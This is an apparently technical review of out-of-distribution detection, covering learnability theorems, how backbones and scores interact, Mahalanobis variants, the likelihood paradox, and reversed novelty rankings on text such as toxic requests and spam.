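The algorithm isn't given $\alpha$, which matters when known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose half of each kind fall in a region where the two are indistinguishable. A rule that accepts inputs in this region misses half the novel ones, and a rule that flags them raises false alarms on half the known ones. If 10% of inputs are novel, accepting gives an error of 5% and flagging gives 45%. If 90% are novel, the figures swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can reliably choose the better rule. For the retailer, a message such as "How long does it take?" falls in the overlap because it could be about a delivery or a medicine.

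*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on the share of novel inputs.

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. The 2022 theorem assumes that the available rules have limited flexibility, that at least one rule would flag any given input, and that rules can accept infinitely many inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger version without the limit on flexibility. They explain that any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and novel inputs might lie in any of them. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps may accept every novel input, while one that flags them also flags most new inputs of the known kind, since these rarely repeat the examples exactly.

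They also show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all non-overlapping distributions, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are novel. If 1% of inputs are novel, that bound is 0.99%. Accepting every input gives an error of 1%, so no detector can guarantee an improvement of more than 0.01 percentage points across all such distributions.

Detection can be learned under some stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues prove that, when detection rules are based on standard neural networks and familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, so no training set could come close to covering them.

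A more useful assumption is that every novel input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible known input. A detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example. It will never accept a novel input, and its false alarms disappear as the examples fill the known region. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a sample size fixed in advance is enough for this if the known region is bounded. They also prove positive results for near novelty when the density of known or novel inputs changes smoothly enough.

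The required sample can still be impractically large. If known data filled a 20-dimensional cube with sides of 10 and the gap were 1, covering the cube would take at least $5^{20}$ examples, or about 95 trillion. Real data usually occupy a much smaller region, which may be why simple distances work as well as they do.

A detector that reads internal vectors needs a gap between those vectors. Collapse gives the red circle and the red triangle identical representations even though the images are some distance apart, which removes the gap that the positive result requires. Distance-preserving training keeps a gap of at least $L_1\tau$, although this bound may be tiny in a deep network.

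Assuming a gap is a valid answer to the theorem, provided the gap exists. The operator's reply again changes the goal, from detecting all possible novel inputs to detecting a short list of plausible ones. The theory supports this change. Fang and colleagues prove that, with one known distribution and bounded inputs, detection is learnable exactly when a single available rule can come close to the lowest error on known inputs and on every permitted kind of novel input at once. The retailer might well find such a rule for medical and legal questions, but the result would not cover a kind of request missing from its list.

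## Does the detector or the model's representation decide the result?

If the internal vectors limit what any score can detect, a better backbone may matter more than a better score. When researchers publish a new score, it usually beats earlier ones in their own tests. But a score that does well on one backbone can do badly on another, even with the same known and novel images.

Janiak and colleagues make the strongest case for the backbone. They tested six versions of the Mahalanobis distance on 12 vision transformers, with ImageNet as the known data and the usual five novel collections. The six were the plain and relative distances, each computed on the original vectors, on unit-length vectors and on vectors rescaled by a method of their own. Averaged over the 12 backbones, FPR95 varied only from 35.3% to 37.2% between versions. The plain distance alone varied from 25.3% on the best backbone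 to 45.7% on the worst. (They do not say which class is positive in their FPR95.)

However, comparing two points with twenty exaggerates the backbone's role, because six versions of one distance are likely to behave alike, and averaging over backbones hides the cases where they differ. The full results cover 21 backbones and several other kinds of score. The table gives FPR95 for five of the backbones. "Top raw score" is the classifier's highest class score before softmax.

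| Backbone | Top raw score | k-nearest neighbours | ViM | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K | 25.8% | 35.1% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 33.1% |
| EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K | 34.3% | 55.0% | 32.9% | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| DINOv2 | 32.8% | 40.2% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| ViT-L | 29.8% | 34.3% | 25.0% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DeiT3-L | 65.9% | 35.9% | 39.7% | 36.6% | 37.6% |

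The top raw score is the best of the five detectors on BEiTv2 and by far the worst on DeiT3-L. Switching from the plain to the relative distance cuts the error by 20 points on EVA02 but raises it by 8 points on DINOv2.

Testing these five scores and the top softmax probability on all 21 backbones gives 126 results. About a third of their variance comes from differences between backbones, a third from differences between scores, and a third from how well each score suits each backbone. The split would change with a different set of scores, but here the backbone alone clearly does not determine the result. On every backbone, the best and worst of the six scores are at least 11 points apart, and on DeiT3-L they are 30 points apart.

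Classification accuracy is a poor guide to which backbone will work well for detecting novel inputs. One vision transformer with 78.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 35.7% under the plain distance, while a BEiTv2 model with 85.5% accuracy had 40.2%.

### Two measurements of shape

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the known data that would predict how well the Mahalanobis distance works on a backbone. They settled on two: local intrinsic dimensionality and the within-class spectral slope.

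Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the data really vary in around a given vector. *SupLID* (2025) explains it through the volume of a ball, which grows as $r^d$ in $d$ dimensions. If doubling the radius around a vector takes in four times as many neighbours, the data there are roughly two-dimensional, and if it takes in eight times as many, they are roughly three-dimensional. The vectors themselves may still have a thousand coordinates. In practice, the estimate uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

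$$m(z) = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

With three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the estimated dimension is about 3.3. With distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is about 19. Similar distances give a higher estimate because in many dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Janiak and colleagues use 50 neighbours and average the estimates over the dataset.

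The spectral slope $s$ describes how unevenly the vectors vary around their class means in different directions. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of each variance against its rank, with the directions of the within-class covariance ranked from largest variance to smallest. The magnitude $|s|$ is 0.69 if each variance is half the one before, and 0.11 if each is 10% smaller.

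Across backbones, the Mahalanobis distance and its variants tended to have lower error when the product $m|s|$ was lower. A low value of one factor can offset a high value of the other. For example, a backbone with a dimensionality of 20 and a slope of 0.02 has the same product as one with a dimensionality of 40 and a slope of 0.01.

Some algebra suggests why the slope matters. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a vector and its class mean, and $p_i$ the share of its squared length that lies along direction $i$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

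$$S = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

If two directions have variances of 1 and 0.25, a difference of length 1 scores between 1 and 4, depending on its direction. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, it scores between 1 and 100. A steep fall in variance from one direction to the next can therefore spread out the scores of known inputs, and a threshold high enough to accept 95% of them then accepts more novel inputs too.

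The role of dimensionality is less clear. Janiak and colleagues suggest that when known data vary locally in many directions, novel inputs can deviate from them in more ways, so classes need not be as compact. That would make high dimensionality an advantage, but for a given slope, higher dimensionality also raises the product, and a higher product predicts worse detection.

### Dividing by a power of the length

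The same group's radial scaling changes the geometry without retraining by dividing each vector by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$ for a chosen power $\beta$. The direction stays the same and the length becomes $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. For two vectors with lengths 4 and 9, a $\beta$ of 0 changes nothing, 0.5 gives lengths of 2 and 3, and 1 makes both lengths 1, as in Mahalanobis++. A $\beta$ of −1 widens the gap, giving 16 and 81. A $\beta$ of 2 gives 1/4 and 1/9, so the longer vector becomes the shorter one. After rescaling, the detector computes its means and covariance as usual.

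The best $\beta$ varied widely between backbones and between novel collections. Janiak and colleagues choose it from known data alone:

1. Rescale held-out known vectors with each of a range of values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2.
2. For each value, measure $m$ and $|s|$ again and multiply them.
3. Average the products at the two ends of the range.
4. Pick the value of $\beta$, other than the two ends, whose product is furthest from that average.

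Suppose five values of $\beta$ give products of 3, 5, 8, 6 and 4. The ends average 3.5, so the rule picks the $\beta$ with a product of 8. If the products were 8, 5, 3, 6 and 9, it would pick the one with 3. The rule can choose either the highest product or the lowest, and on most backbones it chooses the highest. This seems to conflict with the pattern across backbones, where a low product goes with good detection. Janiak and colleagues reply that a pattern across models need not determine the best setting within one. That is true, but it also means that an operator can't count on improving a detector by lowering the product.

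The gains over Mahalanobis++ are small. Across the 21 backbones, the average FPR95 was 40.4% for the plain distance, 37.6% with unit-length vectors (Mahalanobis++) and 37.2% with the chosen $\beta$. The rule for choosing $\beta$ helps most where unit-length vectors increase the error. On ViT-L, they raised it from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the rule kept it at 25.3%. On a large EVA02 model, however, the rule raised the error from 37.0% to 40.2%.

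### Neural collapse and the ranking of scores

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ask whether the geometry of a network's representations predicts which score works best for it. They describe this geometry through neural collapse, in which the training vectors of each class converge towards their mean. When the collapse is complete, the class means, measured from the overall mean, also have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. The classifier's weight vector for each class also points the same way as that class's mean.

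With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means is then $-1/(C-1)$, which puts three classes 120 degrees apart and ten classes about 96 degrees apart. Real networks only approach this arrangement, and eight metrics measure how close a network comes. One compares the weights with the class means and is zero when they match exactly. It averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and between 0.85 and 1.27 on fine-tuned vision transformers.

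The CTM detector scores an input by the largest cosine between its vector and any class's weight vector. It suits strongly collapsed networks because known inputs score close to 1, while a novel vector that points between classes scores lower. On VGG-13, detectors based on the raw class scores did best for near novelty, but CTM and other geometric detectors overtook them as novelty increased, possibly because some very unfamiliar images produce long vectors, which inflate the raw class scores. On the vision transformers, which had collapsed much less, the best detectors were often those that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct a vector.

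Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the link by comparing trained networks in pairs. For each pair, they computed how much the networks differed on the eight measurements and how much the ranking of about 20 scores differed between them. The correlation between the two differences was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.70 for the vision transformers. Similar scores therefore tend to work well on networks with similar geometry. The correlations don't show that more collapse improves detection, or how much of a detector's performance geometry explains. Controlling for performance on known images left correlations of 0.32 to 0.59. When they also controlled for the training dataset, the link remained significant in three of the four groups.

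In a harder test, they predicted which scores would work well on a different architecture. They used the eight measurements of VGG-13 networks to fit a model that chooses promising scores, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. It shortlisted about 8 of 22 scores for each network. They measured how far the best shortlisted score fell short of the best of all 22. Compared with always using CTM, the shortlist reduced this shortfall by 55% for near novelty, 75% for mid and 80% for far.

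An operator would not get that full benefit, because the measure assumes that someone picks the best of the eight. A random list of eight also tends to contain a good score. Compared with random lists, the reductions were 36%, 36% and 65%. On 47 ImageNet classifiers, the predicted lists were only slightly better than random, with an average shortfall of 1.05 against 1.25. For far novelty on encoders trained without class labels, the predicted lists did much worse than always using Mahalanobis++ (8.08 against 0.85). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the method selects detectors well only between closely related convolutional networks.

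### Whether scale makes the choice unimportant

The choice of detector may matter only when representations are weak. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two very different detectors on 59 pairs of a backbone and a detection task, 51 in vision and 8 in language. Neither detector used class labels, and the backbones were not trained further.

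The global detector was a Mahalanobis distance with one Gaussian for all the known data. The local one, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the known vectors to estimate how their density changes around any point. From this it computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the log-density and $\kappa$ measures its curvature. ReSCOPED learns which values of $T$ are common among known inputs and treats rare values as novel. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $T$ is $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$, which is close to 1 for nearly all known vectors if $d$ is large. A vector exactly at the mean has a $T$ of 0, so ReSCOPED would flag it, although its Mahalanobis distance is also 0.

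The table gives AUROCs for the image model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3 at different sizes. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet, tested here against SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Known data | Backbone | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | DINOv3, small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| ImageNet-200 | DINOv3, base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet-200 | DINOv3, large | 0.887 | 0.882 |
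| Assistant requests | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Assistant requests | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| Film reviews | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Film reviews | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On ImageNet-200, the gap between detectors shrank from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005 as the DINOv3 models got larger. Near-perfect scores would shrink any gap, and many of the other image tests had them, but ImageNet-200 did not. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve.

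The film review results complicate this. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.965 with BERT, a much older and smaller model, and did better than any of the Qwen3 results. The gap between the detectors closed mainly because ReSCOPED improved, while the larger model did little for the Mahalanobis distance.

Two detectors are also a narrow basis for a general claim. Janiak and colleagues' results offer a partial check, with k-nearest neighbours as the local detector and the plain Mahalanobis distance, this time with class labels, as the global one. On their four large transformers, the two differed by 0.4, 0.7, 1.4 and 9.0 points of FPR95. On DeiT3-L, one of the four, the top raw score was still about 30 points worse than either. Scale may make some distance-based detectors perform more similarly, but it does not bring every score up to their level.

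### One backbone, many layers

A backbone produces a different representation at every layer, but so far "the representation" has meant the final vector. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven kinds of pretrained vision model and found that a single middle layer rarely beat the last one. Combining layers helped more, especially with CLIP.

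CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Meza De la Jara and colleagues make the same comparison at intermediate layers, then average the top class probabilities from the selected layers. A low average suggests that the image is novel.

They choose the layers without novel examples or labels. For each candidate combination, which always includes the last layer, they compute the averaged scores of known images and sort them into bins. They then pick the combination with the lowest entropy:

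$$H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. If four bins hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the images, the entropy is 0.94, and if they hold 25% each, it is 1.39. The rule therefore prefers combinations that give known images similar scores. That leaves less room for overlap with novel images, provided the novel images score differently. A combination that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

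With ImageNet as the known data and the detector set to accept 95% of known images, the method cut the average share of novel images that a mid-sized CLIP model accepted from 42.3% to 30.7%. The share fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN scenes. With a larger CLIP model, the average barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%.

Randomly chosen layers did about as well on average, but their results varied much more. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging several layers, and the entropy rule mainly makes that gain more consistent. The best combinations also differed between known datasets. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly reports that how useful intermediate layers are depends on whether the images change in class or appearance. It too recommends combining layers rather than relying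 on a particular one.

### Correlation across backbones

A model's training can change how well a detector works. Janiak and colleagues tested two vision transformers with the same architecture and similar training recipes, one trained only on ImageNet and the other pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K. The plain distance had an FPR95 of 45.7% on the first model and 35.7% on the second. ImageNet-21K contains the classes in SSB-hard, which could explain part of the improvement, but FPR95 also fell on NINCO, from 55.7% to 40.5%.

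The second model's error was 53.2% before its final fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning reduced the error of the plain distance by 17.5 points, but that of the relative distance by only 2.2. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues, which found that no detector was best for all of 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained.

It is much less certain that the measured geometry causes these effects. Most of the backbones differ in architecture, size, training data and recipe at once, and any of these could affect both the geometry and the detector's performance. Janiak and colleagues changed the geometry directly by rotating the difference vectors, evening out how those vectors spread over the directions, and reshaping the variances. Each change altered the spread of scores for known inputs as the algebra predicts. But these experiments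 measured only known inputs, so they do not establish that a narrower spread makes the detector miss fewer novel inputs.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the low-variance directions from the final vectors of convolutional networks, which improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. Most of their collapse measurements hardly changed, so something else must explain most of the improvement. They acknowledge that the link between collapse and detector rankings may not be causal, and propose training networks with controlled degrees of collapse. According to their paper, Harun and colleagues have done this and found that more collapse helped detection but hurt performance on unfamiliar data. That is better evidence of causation, though it concerns how well detection works rather than which score to choose.

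### When the backbone is fixed

An operator who cannot change the backbone can still choose the score and the layer, and both choices make a large difference. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a safer default than the plain distance or the top raw score. Across the 21 backbones, its FPR95 never exceeded 44.9%, while the plain distance reached 56.5% and the top raw score 65.9%. However, the relative distance needs class labels, and it was the second-worst of the six scores on DINOv2.

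Measurements of known data can suggest a rescaling or a set of layers, but trying several scores on a few realistic novel examples is probably more useful. The operator should hold back some examples for a final check, because the score that does best among many on a small sample will look better than it is.

An operator can also change the representation by running a separate encoder beside the deployed model, which stays unchanged. Ganguly and colleagues did this with three text encoders. It works even if the assistant is available only through a paid service. Barkley and colleagues' results suggest starting with a large general-purpose model and a single Gaussian, which needs no labels. Their more elaborate detector added only 5.4 milliseconds to Qwen3's processing of a request and could reject the request before the model began to answer. But the retailer would still pay to run a second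 model on every request. A request might also look ordinary in the second model's vectors even when the deployed assistant handles it badly.

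## Does a higher score mean a more novel input?

A score can carry information about novelty and still rank novel inputs as less novel than familiar ones. The best-known case comes from generative models, which learn the distribution of their training images and can compute the likelihood of a new one, so low likelihood can be used as a sign of novelty. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, then gave it photographs of house numbers. The house numbers had higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images.

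They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and the density at a typical house number is about $2^{3300}$ times as high. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect on both pairs of collections. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihood.

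Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the variance of the images. The two collections have similar mean pixel values, but pixel values vary less in the images of house numbers. If likelihood falls with distance from the mean, the collection with values closer to the mean has higher likelihood on average. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits.

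Distance-based detectors can fail in the same way. The log-likelihood of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so an input with higher likelihood also has a smaller distance.

### Explanations since 2018

An early remedy was to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Under this rule, as with ReSCOPED, an input at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian counts as novel, even though no point has a higher likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test that worked on several of the difficult pairs of collections.

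Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to errors in the models instead. Nobody would expect even an infinite sample from the CIFAR-10 distribution to include an image of a house number, so a correct model would give such an image a likelihood of zero.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign higher likelihoods to novel images than to known ones and still generate convincing images. The likelihood is a probability density, and a region's probability is its density times its volume. Suppose a model gives a region a billionth of its total probability, but the region has only a trillionth of the volume that the known data occupy. The density there is a thousand times as high, yet the model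 will almost never generate an image from that region. Simple images vary in fewer directions (they have lower local intrinsic dimensionality) and so take up less volume, which would explain why the error happens only when the novel images are simpler than the known ones. The paper's detector therefore accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimensionality are high.

Even a perfect density model would not determine which inputs are unusual, because density depends on how we represent the data. Suppose points A and B have densities of 0.5 and 0.1. Stretching the axis tenfold around A, but not around B, lowers A's density to 0.05, so A now looks more unusual than B. The stretch loses no information, since we could reverse it. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that an invertible change of this kind can put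 the points' densities in any order.

Switching from pixels to a network's internal vectors also changes the representation, and it can fix a reversal or leave one in place. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, while one trained on a classifier's final vectors detected house numbers much better. With ImageNet as the known data, likelihood had an average AUROC over four novel collections of 0.93 using vectors from the image model DINOv2 and 0.64 using vectors from another encoder, MAE. With MAE, the AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.41.

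Researchers are still working on the problem in pixel-based models. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) corrects the ranking by disturbing an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of known images. The correction works even if the generative model receives only noise instead of the image, so most of the detection may come from the comparison with stored images.

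### When a score mostly measures length

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine features of how a text's representation changes across layers to look for reversed rankings in language models. Four describe how much the token vectors turn between adjacent layers, and a fifth measures this turning at one early layer. Two track how the spread of the token vectors changes with depth. The last two compare the outputs of each layer's two main parts, attention and the feed-forward network, in direction and relative size. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance of these nine numbers from their mean over 200 to 250 known texts.

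The tests covered toxic requests to a chatbot, jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), hateful tweets and spam text messages. In each test, the known data were ordinary texts from the same collection. The main backbone was Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters.

In three of the four collections, the novel texts were also much longer. Spam messages had 2.3 times as many tokens as ordinary ones on average, and jailbreak prompts had 3.3 times as many as harmless prompts. A score that rises with length would look like a good detector here. Suppose 80 of 100 ordinary messages are short, 80 of 100 spam messages are long, and a score depends only on whether a message is long. The spam message scores higher in 64% of spam-ordinary pairs and ties in 32%, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

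To control for length, Saghir divided the texts into up to ten bins by token count and drew equal numbers of known and novel texts from each bin. In the example, this would leave 20 short and 20 long messages of each kind, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5. The table shows AUROCs before and after matching. It includes versions of D2HScore and the TV score that Saghir adapted to use the input instead of the model's answer.

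| Novel texts | Adapted D2HScore | Adapted TV score | Nine-feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

Matching inputs by length reduced the adapted D2HScore's performance on spam from excellent to barely better than chance. The adapted TV score improved from 0.528 to 0.805 on the same task, so length seems to have been hiding its signal. The nine-feature distance still had low AUROCs on toxic requests and hateful tweets after matching.

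These results don't contradict the published results for D2HScore and the TV score, which concern generated answers and different tasks. Matching also changes which texts are in the test. Only 30% of the spam data remained, 59 messages of each kind, so the drop could partly reflect which messages were left. But length also causes trouble in related tasks. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of methods for detecting false statements by language models, reports that response length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors.

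### One set of features, two rankings

The nine features appear to contain some useful information about toxicity and hate, despite the distance score's low AUROCs. Saghir trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both tasks and tested it on held-out texts matched for length. On hateful tweets, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score had 0.444 on the same features and tweets. On toxic requests, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457.

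The classifier is only modestly accurate, but it ranks the texts in the right direction. It seems to rely mostly on where a text lies relative to the known data, and less on how far away it is. Saghir fitted a flexible curve to the distance alone, using the same labels, and got AUROCs of only 0.547 and 0.537.

The distance score fails because it combines two properties of a group, the position of its centre and its spread. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the known data, and let a group have mean $\nu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For any member $x$,

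$$x-\mu = (x-\nu) + (\nu-\mu)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^2\big] = (\nu-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The cross term disappears because $x-\nu$ averages to zero. The average squared distance is therefore the squared shift of the group's centre plus the group's variance. The same holds for the Mahalanobis distance in many dimensions, with both terms measured in its rescaled units.

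Suppose known inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their average squared distance from 0 is 1. A novel group with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 has an average squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its members tend to be closer to 0 than the known inputs, even though its mean is further away. If both groups are normally distributed, distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.41, while the value itself has an AUROC of 0.67.

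The real data follow this pattern. Toxic requests and hateful tweets had centres further from the reference than ordinary texts did, but they varied less. For hateful tweets, the more distant centre added 0.4 to the average squared distance relative to ordinary tweets, and the smaller spread subtracted 2.1. For spam, the more distant centre added 5.1 relative to ordinary messages and the larger spread added 4.3, and the distance score ranked the texts correctly.

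Saghir does not identify why the toxic and hateful texts vary less. It is probably partly because the known data are often a broad mixture, while the novel group is one narrow kind of input. *Testing the Test* (2026) describes this in image tests where all classes but one count as normal. The left-out class can fall where normal images are common, while some normal images lie further out. The retailer's past requests are also a broad mixture, from one-word questions to long complaints, while similar questions about one medicine might vary much less.

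### What happens when the spreads are equal

To test the role of spread, Saghir moved each novel text's features towards or away from the centre of its own group by a common factor

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\text{spread of known group}}{\text{spread of novel group}}}$$

This makes the two spreads equal without moving either centre. In the one-dimensional example, $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{1/0.25} = 2$. The novel group's average squared distance rises from 0.5 to 1.25, and the AUROC rises from 0.41 to 0.54.

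The table gives AUROCs for held-out texts. Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, provided a further test on new data.

| Novel texts | Original spread | Equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | 0.742 | 0.636 |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 0.467 | 0.488 |

Equalizing the spread corrected the ranking for toxic requests and hateful tweets but made spam harder to detect, because spam's wide spread had helped raise its scores. The experiment supports the explanation, but an operator could not use it as a fix, because it requires knowing which texts are novel. It also changes the features directly and may produce combinations of features that no real text would have.

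On Civil Comments, equalising the spread made the average squared distance higher for toxic comments than for ordinary ones, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5. This is possible because AUROC measures how often a novel input scores higher than a known one, so a few very high scores can raise the average with little effect on the AUROC. If five known inputs all score 2 and five novel ones score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, the novel average is 3, but the AUROC is only 0.2.

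Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that, without ties, adjusting a score changes its AUROC by the share of pairs of known and novel inputs that the adjustment corrects minus the share that it spoils. If an adjustment corrects 3 of 25 pairs and spoils 5, the AUROC falls by 0.08, whatever happens to the average scores. They tried moving internal vectors towards known classes, which could plausibly make known images look more familiar. One version improved AUROC on held-out validation data but, with the same settings, reduced it on the target benchmarks.

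They also prove that any adjustment that changes the ranking lowers the AUROC for some kind of novel input. Suppose an adjustment reverses the order of inputs $x$ and $y$, where $y$ originally had the higher novelty score. If all known inputs are copies of $x$ and all novel ones are copies of $y$, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. This case is unrealistic, but it shows why equal spread could help with one novel group and hurt with another.

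### How common the reversals are

The reversals do not seem to result from how Saghir chose the features. Repeating the selection four times, each time without the task under test, gave AUROCs of 0.430 for toxic requests and 0.431 for hateful tweets. Jailbreak prompts and spam still ranked correctly. Across five backbones with up to 4 billion parameters, 19 of 20 results stayed on the same side of chance. The exception was toxic requests on one small model, where the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

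New examples from the original collections gave weaker support. The AUROC for hateful tweets was below chance, with a 95% interval of 0.405 to 0.492. The interval for toxic requests was 0.374 to 0.540, which includes 0.5, so that result could be due to chance.

On Civil Comments, comments rated at most 0.10 for toxicity were the known data and those rated at least 0.80 were novel. A first test was inconclusive, with an AUROC of 0.478 and an interval that included 0.5. Saghir then settled the procedure before extracting features for a larger test, which gave an AUROC of 0.467. Its interval, 0.448 to 0.487, was entirely below 0.5, so novel comments tended to score slightly lower than known ones. Without length matching, the AUROC was 0.496.

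Another test with a procedure fixed in advance used ironic tweets as the novel group. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.435, compared with 0.614 for a classifier trained on labelled tweets. Using the average distance to the ten nearest known tweets instead gave 0.415, so the problem was not specific to the Mahalanobis distance. As with hate speech, the ironic tweets were centred further from the reference but were less spread out.

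Ten earlier evaluations showed no other significant reversal. Five had AUROCs above chance, including 0.792 for a change of topic and 0.711 for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. The other five were inconclusive. Distance scores therefore risk reversing on particular groups of inputs, but they don't reverse in general.

Scores other than the nine features can also be reversed. Nearest-neighbour distance between final-layer vectors had an AUROC of only 0.302 on toxic requests, though it reached 0.891 on spam. The average likelihood of each token also ranked spam backwards in the development tests, similar to the reversal with images of house numbers. Treating unlikely text as novel gave an AUROC of 0.298, because spam was usually more predictable than ordinary messages.

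The results are more encouraging for the retailer, whose novel requests mostly differ in subject. Saghir compared the final-layer and nine-feature scores on six collections where the topic or intent changed. The final-layer score did better on all six, with AUROCs from 0.573 on bank requests to 0.921, compared with 0.504 to 0.681 for the nine-feature score.

### Why a known reference set cannot fix the sign

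Reversing a score's sign swaps the order of every pair of inputs, so an AUROC of $A$ becomes $1-A$. This raises the AUROC for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.556 but lowers it for spam from 0.742 to 0.258. An operator therefore needs to know which kind of novel input will arrive before deciding whether to reverse the score.

We cannot tell from the known data whether a higher or lower score is the better sign of a novel input. In the one-dimensional example, the novel group with a variance of 0.25 has a smaller average squared distance than the known inputs. A novel group with the same centre but a variance of 4 has an average of 4.25, far above that of the known inputs, even though the reference set is the same.

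Saghir chose the sign for each task using about 50 known and 50 novel labelled examples, then tested it on separate texts. All four choices were correct, and the average AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.625. With 50 examples of each kind, though, a score whose true AUROC is 0.444 would appear to be above 0.5, and so get the wrong sign, about one time in six. With 300 of each, this would happen about one time in a hundred.

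Choosing the sign on the same examples used for the final test guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5. The AUROC then measures how well the score separates the groups, but not whether the detector would have worked as designed.

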